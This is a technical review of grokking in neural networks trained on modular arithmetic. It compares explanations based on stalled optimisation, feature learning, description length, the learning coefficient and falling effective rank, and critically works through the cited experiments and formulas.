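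With plain gradient descent, ⊥Grad moves the weights only at right angles to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem their norm can never fall. This makes it one of the clearest demonstrations that generalisation doesn't need a falling norm. It is less clear as evidence about the delay. When the steps are small, ⊥Grad does nearly the same thing as rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step. Khanh and colleagues did this and their networks still grokked late at high norms, so preventing the weights from growing is evidently not enough to remove the delay. However, they began only after memorisation, when the logits were probably already large, whereas ⊥Grad acts from the first step. The size of the logits when growth stops may therefore matter a good deal.

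Grokking also depends on how easily the network can overfit. Each sum is normally encoded as 226 values, nearly all of them zero. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number in the sum a random code of 14 binary digits, training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation. The delay therefore depends on the input format as well as the task.

Stalled optimisation explains two cases less well. The first is Power and colleagues' original million-step run, which grokked without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues suggest that sudden spikes in training, which adaptive optimisers sometimes produce, can free a network from collapse, but they leave this open. The second is their own finding that α alone could not produce grokking in deeper networks without regularisation, even with squared-error loss. Squared error involves no softmax and penalises logits that overshoot their targets,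 so something else must have prevented those networks from grokking.

### Grokking without trained weights

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, observed grokking in a system without gradient descent or softmax. They used kernel machines, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. An ordinary kernel machine cannot learn features, because its measure of similarity never changes. They added feature learning by repeating three steps:

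1. Fit the training data exactly, using the current measure of similarity.
2. Work out which directions in the input have the most influence on the predictions, averaged over the training examples.
3. Change the measure of similarity so that the influential directions count for more.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. The test loss stayed flat for the first eight rounds, and soon afterwards test accuracy rose sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, the matrix from step 2 gradually developed a pattern in which the entry for a first number a and a second number b depended only on their difference or, in some cases, only on their sum. Fourier waves are the natural building blocks of such matrices, which connects the matrices to the addition algorithm that neural networks learn.

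Mallinar and colleagues found that the kernel machine had lacked only this pattern. They filled a matrix with random numbers arranged in the pattern and used it to transform the inputs. An ordinary kernel machine then generalised without learning any features. The transformation also helped neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table. They reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but failed to reach it in 3,000 epochs on the usual ones.

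These results show that grokking in modular arithmetic does not always require gradient descent on weights, weight decay, rounding errors in the softmax, or a training loss that is still falling. It does not always require the gradual removal of memorised answers either, because the machine refits its data from scratch in each round.

These results don't rule out a role for simplicity. When many exact fits are possible, step 1 produces the one with the smallest norm, as measured by the current features. The machine therefore has a low-norm fit from the first round, but it generalises only once its features suit the task. This suggests that low norm alone isn't enough to cause generalisation. The features themselves may still be getting simpler, depending on how simplicity is measured. Mallinar and colleagues describe them as "not low-rank", but a 61 × 61 block that follows the pattern takes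 only 61 numbers to write down, compared with 3,721 for an arbitrary one.

Neural networks might grok for other reasons, but Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern developing gradually in networks with one hidden layer. Much like weight decay, penalising the total influence measured in step 2 also made those networks grok in cases where they otherwise failed to.

### How far the accounts are rivals

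Feature learning can produce simplicity as a by-product. In the quadratic task that Kumar and colleagues studied, a matrix M summarises which input directions the hidden units respond to. In a wide network, M starts as the identity matrix, with every direction equally strong. The test error is lowest when M is a multiple of ββᵀ, which has a single direction. With 100 inputs, the effective rank of M would fall from 100 to 1 if the network learned the rule perfectly, even with no penalty on complexity and a growing weight norm. The rank falls because the right features for this task happen to lie in one direction, but someone tracking it could mistake the simplification for the cause of generalisation.

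Simplification can also drive feature learning. In Musat's simulation of modular addition, reducing the norm was enough to make the embeddings form circles. Boursier and colleagues describe the two as a single process under weight decay. In their analysis, the network first reaches the solution that lazy training would find, then drifts towards the rich one as its norm falls, so weight decay triggers the shift or speeds it up. The question of whether the falling norm or feature learning caused the jump may therefore have no good answer for networks trained with weight decay. The two accounts can be distinguished mainly in networks trained without it.

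Stalled optimisation is compatible with circuit efficiency for a different reason. It explains why a network gets stuck, but not which solution it learns once training resumes. Like a network held at a fixed norm, a network under ⊥Grad has to increase its margins while its norm stays nearly the same, which favours efficient circuits. ⊥Grad might therefore work by pushing the network towards efficient circuits from the start. Numerical precision doesn't settle the matter either, because if gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, as Varma and colleagues suggest, rounding the gradient to zero would remove that effect too.

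Some experiments do separate the accounts, at least if each one is meant to be complete.

| Account compared with circuit efficiency | Experiment | The account predicts | Circuit efficiency predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow feature learning | Train a grokked network on very few examples | It keeps the rule, since its features are already good | It loses the rule | It lost the rule (Varma and colleagues) |
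| Slow feature learning | Compare norms before and after generalisation, with squared error and no weight decay | The norm can rise | The norm falls | It rose (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Stalled optimisation | Train a grokked network on very few examples with ⊥Grad | It keeps the rule, since nothing is stalled | It loses the rule | Not among the experiments of Prieto and colleagues |

The first two results support opposing explanations. Slow feature learning doesn't explain why a network would abandon good features that still fit its data, and efficiency doesn't explain why a network would move to a solution with a larger norm for the same outputs. The networks differed in loss, optimiser and weight decay, so the results can both be correct. Efficiency may determine which solution a network keeps under weight decay, and feature learning may determine how long the network takes to reach it.

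The third experiment is worth running. With few enough examples, memorising gives larger margins than the rule does for the same norm, so a network that can improve only by becoming more efficient should shift from the rule towards memorising. If it kept the rule, the result would be harder to interpret, because gradient descent may be unable to reach the better solution from the one it already has.

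## Whether the network's description gets shorter

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues treat small weights and low rank as different ways a network can have a short description, measured in bits. The link between short descriptions and generalisation has a firm mathematical basis, but the evidence that networks grok because their descriptions get shorter is much weaker.

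### Why a short description should help

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper bound, since together they reproduce the original.

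Under the minimum description length principle, the best model M of some data D is the one with the lowest total

H(D | M) + C(M),

where C(M) is the number of bits that describe the model, and H(D | M) is the number of further bits that someone who has the model needs to reconstruct the data.

For addition modulo 113, training on 20% of the table means training on 2,554 sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits, so a list of the answers takes about 17,400 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes. A network that has memorised the answers can reproduce them all, but it has to contain the list, so describing the network instead saves no bits. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder might need a few hundred bits, however many sums there are. With only 20 sums, the list would take 136 bits, and memorising would give the shorter description. This fits ungrokking, in which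 networks lose a general rule when their training set becomes too small.

Short descriptions tend to generalise because there are so few of them. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases. The chance that it gets 200 random training examples right is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. There are only about a million different 20-bit descriptions, so even if all of them were this bad, it is very unlikely that any would fit the training data by luck. If the trillion or so 40-bit descriptions were all this bad, we should expect nearly 800 to fit.

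DeMoss and colleagues use a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where R is the error on unseen data, R̂ the error on the training data, K the Kolmogorov complexity of the model and n the number of training examples. The size of a compressed file can stand in for K, because too large a value only loosens the bound.

With 2,554 training sums, the bound can be useful only if the description takes less than a kilobyte, because otherwise the square root term exceeds 1. The one-layer transformers in these experiments have roughly 200,000 weights, which take up about 800 kilobytes. DeMoss and colleagues compress them 30 to 40 times better than a naive method, but by this rough estimate that still leaves 20 kilobytes, about nine times the size of the list of answers. They acknowledge that none of their networks is simple enough for the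 bound to guarantee anything. The theorem therefore gives a reason to measure description length but does not explain why these networks generalise.

### From weights to a file size

Compressing the raw weights reveals little. Much of the information in them is noise, left over from the random starting values and from training, and the file size hardly changes during a run. DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove the detail that the network can do without before they compress it:

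1. Choose a share τ between 0 and 1 and a step size Δ.
2. Split each weight matrix into its singular directions, and keep the fewest whose singular values add up to at least the share τ of the total. If this form takes more numbers than the original matrix, keep the original.
3. Round every number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Compute the loss again. If it has changed by ε or more, reject these settings.
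5. Otherwise, compress the result with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the file size.
6. Repeat with new values of τ and Δ, which an optimiser picks using the earlier results, and report the smallest file.

For a 128 × 512 matrix, the second step saves space only if it keeps at most 102 of the 128 directions. The savings from rounding can be larger. If weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding to steps of 0.01 leaves about 200 possible values, or 7.6 bits per weight, and steps of 0.1 leave about 20 values, or 4.3 bits. Halving every weight while keeping the same step saves only one bit per weight. DeMoss and colleagues therefore consider the weight norm an inadequate measure, because a network with small weights can still store a lot of information in their precise values.

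They mostly set ε to 1, which is a loose tolerance. If the original network gives the right answers a probability close to 100%, the simplified one may give them only about 37% on average. The same rise and fall appeared at other values of ε, so the pattern doesn't depend on this choice.

"The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking" tracks the complexity of transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Complexity rose while the networks memorised their training data and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, it rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

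However, DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks in the main plots with a method designed to make them compressible. Besides weight decay, it adds random noise to the weights, which stops them from storing fine detail, and penalises the entropy of the singular values, which favours fewer directions. The measuring procedure removes the same two kinds of detail, so the training method itself accounts for part of the fall in file size. For networks trained with weight decay alone, the result depends more on how compressibility is measured. A simpler procedure that only rounds the weights did not show the rise and fall for addition or subtraction. DeMoss and colleagues attribute this to the simpler procedure's looser estimates, which are about twice as large.

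The comparison with unregularised networks doesn't establish a cause either. Regularisation might shorten the description and help the network generalise separately, or rounding errors may have stalled the unregularised networks before their complexity could fall. Prieto and colleagues' StableMax networks would be a good test, because they grokked without regularisation while their norm grew. If their compressed size fell before they generalised, a shorter description could explain grokking in a case where a falling norm can't.

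### Counting linear functions

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu and colleagues measure the computation a network performs rather than its weights. A ReLU network applies one linear function in each region of its input space. Their measure, the linear mapping number, extends the count of these functions to networks with smooth activation functions.

Liu and colleagues test whether two inputs share a linear function by running the network at 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them and checking whether each output changes linearly. The score is the squared correlation between the output and the position along the line, averaged over the outputs. A straight line scores 1, and a symmetric parabola scores 0. They put the scores for all pairs of inputs in a matrix, turn its eigenvalues into shares, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares, as in effective rank.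 If the inputs form three equal groups, with perfect scores within each group and zero between groups, the result is 3. For a network with no nonlinear units, the result is always 1, however large its weights.

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers and marks the digits that differ. Between memorisation and generalisation, the linear mapping number fell steadily and was almost proportional to changes in test loss. The weight norm had a more complicated, curved relationship with test loss, and they count this against the weight norm.

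That is only modest evidence, because two quantities that fall over the same period will correlate whatever the cause. The straight-line relationship also comes from measuring from the first hidden layer, the most favourable starting point. Measured from there, the number fell throughout the delay, but measured from the embeddings or the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation. Liu and colleagues give the plausible explanation that the embeddings come before any processing and the second hidden layer is so close to the output that it mostly follows the training curve.

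The XOR network is the awkward case because its linear mapping number rose from about 15 to about 20 after it had generalised, before falling again. Each of the five digits has four possible input pairs, and a network can treat (0,1) and (1,0) as one case or two, which would give 5 × 3 = 15 or 5 × 4 = 20 linear functions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network temporarily switched to the 20-function solution because it couldn't yet handle the symmetry perfectly. They did not look inside the network to check, but if they are right, a network can move from a simpler general solution to a more complex one when the complex one gives better results.

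### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models in which many different weight settings produce the same function. It measures complexity by how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a smaller value means a simpler solution.

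Consider a model with two weights. If its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so the learning coefficient λ, which is the exponent of ε, is 1. If its loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, those settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. When ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of 10. Specifying a setting in the smaller region therefore takes 6.6 more bits for the disc but only 3.3 more for the strip, so a lower learning coefficient means a shorter description.

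The theory ranks solutions by their free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples and L the average training loss at the solution. The first term corresponds to the cost of describing the data and the second to the cost of describing the model. A Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weight settings according to how well they fit, gives each region a probability proportional to exp(−F). Suppose two regions fit 500 examples equally well and have learning coefficients of 200 and 500. Their free energies differ by 300 × log 500, or about 1,860, so the learner would favour the simpler region by a factor of e¹⁸⁶⁰.

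Such a learner would almost never memorise, whereas a grokking network memorises first. Free energy can explain a switch between solutions as the training set grows, but in grokking the training set stays the same. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) accept this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In their account, the learning coefficient determines which solution is preferable, and the optimiser determines when the network reaches it.

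For a real network, researchers estimate λ by letting noise move the weights near a solution and measuring how much the loss rises. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, did this for one-layer networks. The estimate was about eight times the modulus for networks that had learned addition. For networks that had memorised tables of random answers, it grew roughly with the square of the modulus and differed from the number of training examples by a constant. At a modulus of 25, these trends give about 200 for addition and 500 for random answers, the values in the example above. The quadratic trend held well only up to a modulus of 25.

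The number of key frequencies a network learned hardly affected its complexity by this measure. At modulus 53, different runs learned between four and seven circles in the embedding, one for each key frequency, but their complexity estimates were within about 10% of each other.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also made estimates during training, and these tracked the test loss even though they used only training data. But the theory assumes a network that has settled at a minimum, and Panickssery and Vaintrob warn that estimates at other points are sensitive to the settings. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the curve doesn't clearly show where generalisation starts, and that falling training loss might explain its shape.

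Cullen and colleagues answered part of this objection by training two-layer networks, whose units square their input, on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. After training accuracy had levelled off, the estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The curvature of the loss, a standard measure of sharpness, followed a similar course until the networks had generalised. Afterwards the learning coefficient kept falling while the curvature rose. The solution was becoming simpler in the theory's sense while also becoming sharper, so a low learning coefficient is not the same thing as flatness.

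Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the coefficient, but these do not support their account as well as the experiments do. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, where p is the modulus. One of these is redundant, because doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged. With K units, a typical exact solution therefore has

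λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For modulus 53 and 1,024 units, the formulas from Cullen and colleagues give a coefficient of about 80,900 for the general solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for a memorising network. These values aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Taken literally, they would make the general solution more complex, which is the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues argue. They also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has, which would lower the general solution's value. The evidence that the general solution has the lower coefficient comes from the measurements, not from these formulas.

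Their measurements also show the final coefficient growing in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width learned the same task. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only slight growth with size in a different architecture. If the coefficient measured only the complexity of the rule, it should not depend on width.

### More compression without grokking

If compression makes a grokking network generalise, we might expect grokked networks to be unusually compact. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared grokked networks with networks that had learned steadily. They switched between the two kinds of training by changing only the size of the initial weights, not the data, architecture or regularisation.

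One task was addition modulo 113. The other was to decide whether a 16 × 16 grid came from the ordered or the disordered phase of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each site on the grid points up or down. On both tasks, the grokked and the steadily trained networks learned the same features. In modular addition, units in both kinds of network responded mainly to the sine and cosine of a single frequency. In the Ising task, units in the final layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring sites disagree.

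To measure compressibility, Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer and plotted test accuracy against the share deleted. If a is the area under this curve, compressibility is

c = 1/(1 − a).

A network that kept perfect accuracy until it had lost 80% of its weights, and then got everything wrong, would score 5. One that did so until it had lost 96% would score 25.

Among the steadily trained addition networks, smaller initial weights led to greater compressibility, while the grokked networks all scored about the same. Manning-Coe and colleagues report a highest score of 25, five times that of the grokked networks. But this required raising weight decay tenfold, so the factor of five doesn't compare networks trained under the same regularisation. The wave structure was also breaking down in the networks that scored highest, and with 30% more weight decay they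 stopped learning altogether. The claims of "same features" and "five times the compression" therefore apply to different networks. The advantage of steady training also disappeared when the batch size went from 64 to 200 examples, and it never appeared in the Ising task.

The more secure finding is that networks can learn the same features and still differ a good deal in compressibility. Compressibility showed no correlation with test loss or with the learning coefficient. This comparison covers only networks that had finished training, so it doesn't rule out a large difference between memorising and generalising networks. It does show that compressibility and the learning coefficient can give conflicting results, though both are supposed to capture description length.

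The results also conflict over what happens after generalisation. During grokking on modular addition, compressibility peaked just after the plateau in test accuracy ended, at 67% above its final value, then declined while the waves in the weights became cleaner. Steadily trained networks had a similar peak, 50% above the final value. Cullen and colleagues' learning coefficient kept falling after generalisation, which would mean the networks were still getting simpler. The difference may arise because pruning measures how few weights a network needs, and a network can be closer to a clean mathematical formula but still need more of its weights.

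In the Ising task, the measures of feature learning stayed flat throughout the plateau, while the weights moved almost straight towards zero. The shrinking weight norm was therefore the only clear simplification before the jump to generalisation.

### When a small norm means a short program

The measures of description length and the weight norm might still be connected at a deeper level. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for a certain kind of network,

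min ‖θ‖²/δ² ~ K/log₂ K.

The left side is the smallest squared weight norm of any network that computes a given function, where δ is the smallest nonzero weight the network can store. On the right side, K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows without limit.

The proof has two parts. First, a network with few connections has a short description, because it can be described by listing its nonzero weights. In a network with N of them, each weight's position takes about log₂ N bits, and its value takes only a few more. Second, a short program requires few connections, because a network can store the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, with each nonzero weight carrying about log₂ K bits.

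The result covers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and have a memory that can grow without limit, so they can run any program, whereas the transformers in grokking experiments have a fixed number of layers. The result also assumes that weights come in steps of a fixed size, δ. No nonzero weight can then be smaller than δ, so the minimum norm is in effect a count of connections. Under ordinary weight decay, a network can instead spread its computation over many very small weights, and the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied used most of its 512 units.

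The theorem also concerns enormous programs. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the pattern in Musat's construction needs about 375,000, because the two figures converge very slowly as programs get longer. The construction doesn't work at all below about 65,000 bits, far more than a program for modular addition needs, because the pattern then has fewer positions than the program has bits.

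Musat's theorem describes the best possible network but not how training might find it, which Musat acknowledges and which is the theorem's most important limit for explaining grokking. The network that minimises the loss plus a norm penalty compresses the data almost optimally if the penalty has the right strength for the task. But Musat also finds that as networks of this kind get wider, drawing their weights independently at random yields either almost no networks with a small norm or almost only networks that never produce any output. So even if the smallest-norm network has a short program, small random weights do not automatically favour short programs.

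### What a falling upper bound can mean

The size of a compressed file is an upper bound on complexity, so a shrinking file may mean that the network has become simpler, or only that the compressor can find its structure more easily. In a grokked network's embeddings, for example, a short formula describes the cosine of every number at a given frequency, but bzip2 doesn't search for such formulas. It benefits only from the low rank and coarse rounding that the earlier steps provide.

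A reproducible training run also provides a description of the network that no file compressor would find. The instruction "run this script with this random seed for 1,000 steps" completely specifies the memorising network. Changing the number to 10,000 specifies the network after it has generalised, and adds only a few bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights can therefore never be much more than the length of the script and its data, however large the compressed file becomes. The experiments track the rise and fall in how much structure a limited method can detect. That can still be useful, but it is quite different from the quantity in the theorems.

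Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a different approximation in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and sorted the weights of each layer into four equal bins by size, so that merely shrinking all the weights would make no difference. They then cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, looked up the complexity of each distinct block in a table compiled from the outputs of very small programs, and added a little for repetitions. The total stayed high during memorisation, dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and reached its lowest level by step 100,000. Shrinking alone can't explain the drop, so it is good evidence that the weights became more regular. But Zhang and colleagues say that generalisation emerged in the same interval as the drop, so the result doesn't show which came first.

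They conclude that simplification drives grokking, and illustrate this with an artificial learner that works on waves and deletes any weight below the threshold

√(2β log n / n),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. This learner groks, but its designers built the preference for few weights into it. They acknowledge that it proves nothing about ordinary training. Their explanation of its sudden jump also has a problem. They say that the threshold rises as data accumulate and prunes the memorised weights, but for any n above 2 the formula gives a falling threshold. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 reduces it by a factor of seven.

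None of these experiments changes a network's description length while holding everything else fixed, but DeMoss and colleagues' procedure could be a starting point for one that does. Its first four steps produce a network that is simpler than the original and fits the training data about as well. An experimenter could take a network from the middle of the delay, simplify it this way, and test it on unseen examples. If the simplified network generalised much better than the original, the removed detail must have been holding the original back. If it did no better, a shorter description would not have been enough, and the network would still have had something to learn.

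## Whether rank falls before or after generalisation

A network's description also gets shorter if its weight matrices rely on fewer directions. According to Khanh, Yunis and colleagues found that all the weight matrices became low-rank at the same time as test loss dropped. If the two changes coincide, timing alone can't show which caused the other. Later researchers have therefore saved checkpoints more often, compared networks that grok with networks that don't, and forced networks to have low rank from the start.

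### What effective rank counts

The exact rank of a matrix counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so it hardly changes during training. Effective rank gives small singular values less weight. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an exact rank of 4. The first value makes up 77% of the total and each of the others 7.7%. The entropy of these shares is 0.79, and its exponential, 2.2, is the effective rank.

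Khanh squares the singular values before working out the shares, which gives 1.2 for the same matrix, so numbers from different papers are not directly comparable.

Effective rank can also fall without any direction disappearing. If the first singular value grows from 10 to 20 and the other three stay at 1, effective rank drops from 2.2 to 1.7 because those three make up a smaller share of the total.

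### Timing in transformers that grok

Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1, and 29 of them grokked. They saved each network every 250 steps and focused on the matrix that feeds the MLP block.

The effective rank of this matrix fell twice, and the first fall was unrelated to grokking. Random starting weights are spread over all directions, and weight decay had shrunk them to 2% of their original size by step 4,000. This alone lowered effective rank to about 60% of its starting value, where it levelled off. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured only the second, sharper fall.

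All 29 networks had memorised their training data by step 250, but the second fall in rank was steepest about 900 steps after grokking onset on average, whether onset came at step 6,500 or step 21,000. The times of onset and steepest fall had a correlation of 0.99, so memorisation is unlikely to have triggered the fall. Mehendale and Chopra chose their timing measure using the first 15 runs, where the lag averaged 964 steps, and then tested it on 15 new runs, where it averaged 850.

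The fall started about 1,900 steps before onset, though, and was 37% complete at onset. When it began, test accuracy had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs and averaged 34%. In these transformers, rank therefore falls while the network is generalising. It seems to fall "after" grokking mainly because researchers date grokking from 95% test accuracy, near the end of the rise.

### Networks that memorise and never grok

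Seven of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers memorised their training data but did not generalise within 25,000 steps. After step 4,000, the effective rank of the MLP input matrix fell by 15–23% in these networks, compared with 60% in those that grokked. Six of the seven had a weaker weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, which by itself keeps effective rank higher. Only one had the same weight decay as the networks that grokked, and its effective rank fell by 15%.

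A comparison at a fixed step avoids this problem. At step 12,500, Mehendale and Chopra counted the directions that carried 99% of the matrix's squared singular values. The 20 networks that had already grokked averaged 32 directions, and the nine that would grok later averaged 72. The network that never grokked had 86. All had the same weight decay and amount of training, so neither can explain the difference.

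Other supposed signs of grokking do worse in such comparisons. The embedding becomes more periodic before onset in nearly every run that groks, but it also becomes more periodic in all seven runs that don't. The query matrices, which help determine where attention takes information from, have rank 4 in every run because of the architecture. The network gives its answer at the last input position, which always holds the same symbol, so only the query from that position matters, and each of the four attention heads needs only one direction for it.

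### Counting directions by accuracy

Researchers often measure how compact a solution is by deleting the weakest directions of a matrix until test accuracy drops. This can mislead, because accuracy doesn't change until a wrong answer overtakes the right one. If the right answer leads by 0.1 and deleting some weak directions reduces that lead by 0.3, the network gets the example wrong. If the lead later grows to 0.5, the network still gets the example right after the same deletion. It then seems to need fewer directions than before, although its outputs depend on the deleted ones just as much.

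Mehendale and Chopra found this in a simpler network, an MLP with 128 hidden units that square their input, trained with squared-error loss. Just after onset, the network needed about 110 directions of its first-layer matrix to keep 99% of its test accuracy. By step 20,000 it needed 65. Over the same period, the median margin grew from about 0.1 to 0.47. When they instead counted the directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% of the originals, they got about 122 both before onset and at step 20,000. An untrained network needed 116, so the solution had not become compact.

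In the transformers, the output count did fall. When test accuracy was 16%, 3,000 steps before onset, each of the four main matrices needed between 27 and 53 directions. At onset they needed 11–17, and 3,000 steps later 9–14. Networks that never grokked ended with two to nine times as many. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallisation. The final counts are consistent with the addition algorithm, since the embeddings used about four frequencies and each frequency takes two directions, for a total of about eight.

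By this count, about 85% of the compression in the MLP input matrix came before onset. The matrix needed 28 directions at the start of the window, 16 at onset and 14 at the end. In contrast, 37% of the second fall in its effective rank came before onset. The conclusion that compression follows grokking therefore depends on the measure as well as on the accuracy threshold.

The output count also fits with cleanup. In three of the four matrices, it had completed half its fall 740 to 960 steps before onset. Excluded loss, which rises as memorised answers disappear, had completed half its rise about 1,000 steps before onset. Restricted loss, which falls as the addition algorithm improves, had reached its halfway point nearly 1,000 steps before that. The algorithm was therefore well developed before most of the surplus directions disappeared, and they disappeared at about the same time as the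 memorised answers.

### Why the MLP behaves differently

Squared-error loss explains part of the contrast with the transformer. It required the MLP to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. This target contains every frequency at equal strength, so omitting one changes the outputs by about 14%, which exceeds the test's 10% limit. Cross-entropy only requires the right answer to score highest. MLPs trained with it eventually needed 70–81 directions, but they still needed about 120 just after onset.

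Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining difference to attention, which passes only a few directions to the transformer's MLP block. Their simpler MLP receives both numbers directly and spreads its weights over most of the 48 frequencies. To test whether stronger weight decay was responsible, they raised the cross-entropy MLP's decay so that its weights shrank as much per step as the transformer's. The network grokked much sooner, but its output count stayed near 120.

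In the squared-error MLP, effective rank eventually fell by about 10%, but in all 15 runs the fall began after onset, on average more than 6,000 steps later. It fell because the strongest directions grew. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value doubled, while the total size of the 63 weakest directions stayed about the same.

This late fall depends on the constant, normally 10⁻⁸, that AdamW adds to the gradient's recent size before dividing by it. Once the gradients are smaller than the constant, AdamW behaves like plain gradient descent with a very large learning rate. When Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with a constant of 10⁻⁶, effective rank rose from 115 to 118 and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

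Changing the weight decay also separates the fall in rank from generalisation. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 shrank the late fall in effective rank from 15% to 0.5%, but moved the average onset of generalisation only from step 12,700 to step 13,400. In this network, the fall in rank can hardly have caused generalisation, because it came too late and the network generalised about equally soon when rank barely fell.

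### Longer lags and the effect of normalisation

Khanh found a much longer lag in two-layer MLPs with trainable embeddings, which learned arithmetic modulo 59 at a fixed total weight norm. When the fastest networks grokked addition, the effective rank of the embedding was typically about 50, and it was about 7 at the end of training. After grokking, the rank took a median of 18,000 more steps on addition, and 17,000 on multiplication, to come close to its final level, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. Measuring rank at the moment of grokking would therefore overestimate its final value by a factor of three to five.

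The figures of 900 steps and 18,000 can both be correct, because Mehendale and Chopra dated the steepest part of the fall, whereas Khanh dated the point at which 90% of the remaining fall was complete. A quantity that drops quickly and then levels off slowly would fit both. They also studied different matrices in different networks. Khanh's lag also depends on the percentage chosen. Raising it from 80% to 95% increased the lag from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time taken to grok.

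In another experiment, Khanh compared three architectures under ordinary weight decay and measured how much of the total fall in the embedding's effective rank had happened by the time the network grokked. The figure was 66% for an MLP and 87% for a transformer without layer normalisation. Adding layer normalisation alone reduced the transformer's figure to 25%. Khanh ran each architecture only a few times, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but normalisation evidently can delay most of the fall until after a network has generalised.

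Khanh guessed that layer normalisation delays the fall in rank because it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. To test this, Khanh normalised only the size of the embeddings and set the pass mark in advance. About 90% of the fall still came before grokking, so the guess failed and the delay remains unexplained.

Khanh's 87% and Mehendale and Chopra's measurements largely agree if both include the early decay of the random starting weights. Khanh's percentages already include it. If we include it in Mehendale and Chopra's runs, 78% of the fall in the embedding's effective rank came before onset. Their conclusion therefore depends on leaving the early decay out, though they have a good reason to do so, since it also happens in networks that never grok.

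The strongest evidence in Khanh's data against low rank as a requirement for generalisation comes from the runs at the lowest fixed norm. Their test accuracy on addition levelled off at about 99% without a low-rank embedding; the embedding's effective rank stayed near 42 for all 200,000 steps. Khanh excluded these runs from the timing analysis because they never reached 100% accuracy and never compressed. That is reasonable for dating a compression, but most researchers would count 99% accuracy on unseen sums as grokking.

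Other results suggest that networks first build something and then trim it. Lei and Xu, as summarised by Mehendale and Chopra, describe grokking in transformers as construction followed by compression. They track this through the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Khanh also cites Brown and colleagues, who found that the dimension of a network's activations rose briefly as the network began to generalise, then fell below its earlier level.

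One of Mehendale and Chopra's own experiments fits this pattern. They trained MLPs whose first-layer matrix was a product of two others. The matrix's effective rank dipped to 77 early in training, then climbed to 106 by onset, so the networks used more directions while they were learning to generalise. The rank then fell to about 91 by step 8,000.

### A claim that the collapse comes first

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, of which Khanh is also first author, argues for the opposite order, based on activations instead of weights. For many inputs, the researchers recorded the 128 values that a one-layer transformer passes to its output layer, then calculated how evenly the variation in those values was spread over different directions. On a scale from 0 (all the variation lies along one direction) to 1 (perfectly even), the measure started at about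 0.78 and averaged 0.609 when the networks grokked. This corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to about 19.

They report that this entropy collapsed before generalisation in all ten of their main runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. But they give the same lead for two different definitions of collapse. One is a drop of more than 0.05 within a short window. The other is a fall below 0.609, the average entropy at grokking. That fall can't have come before grokking in every run, because entropy fell steadily until grokking, when it ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A network that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609.

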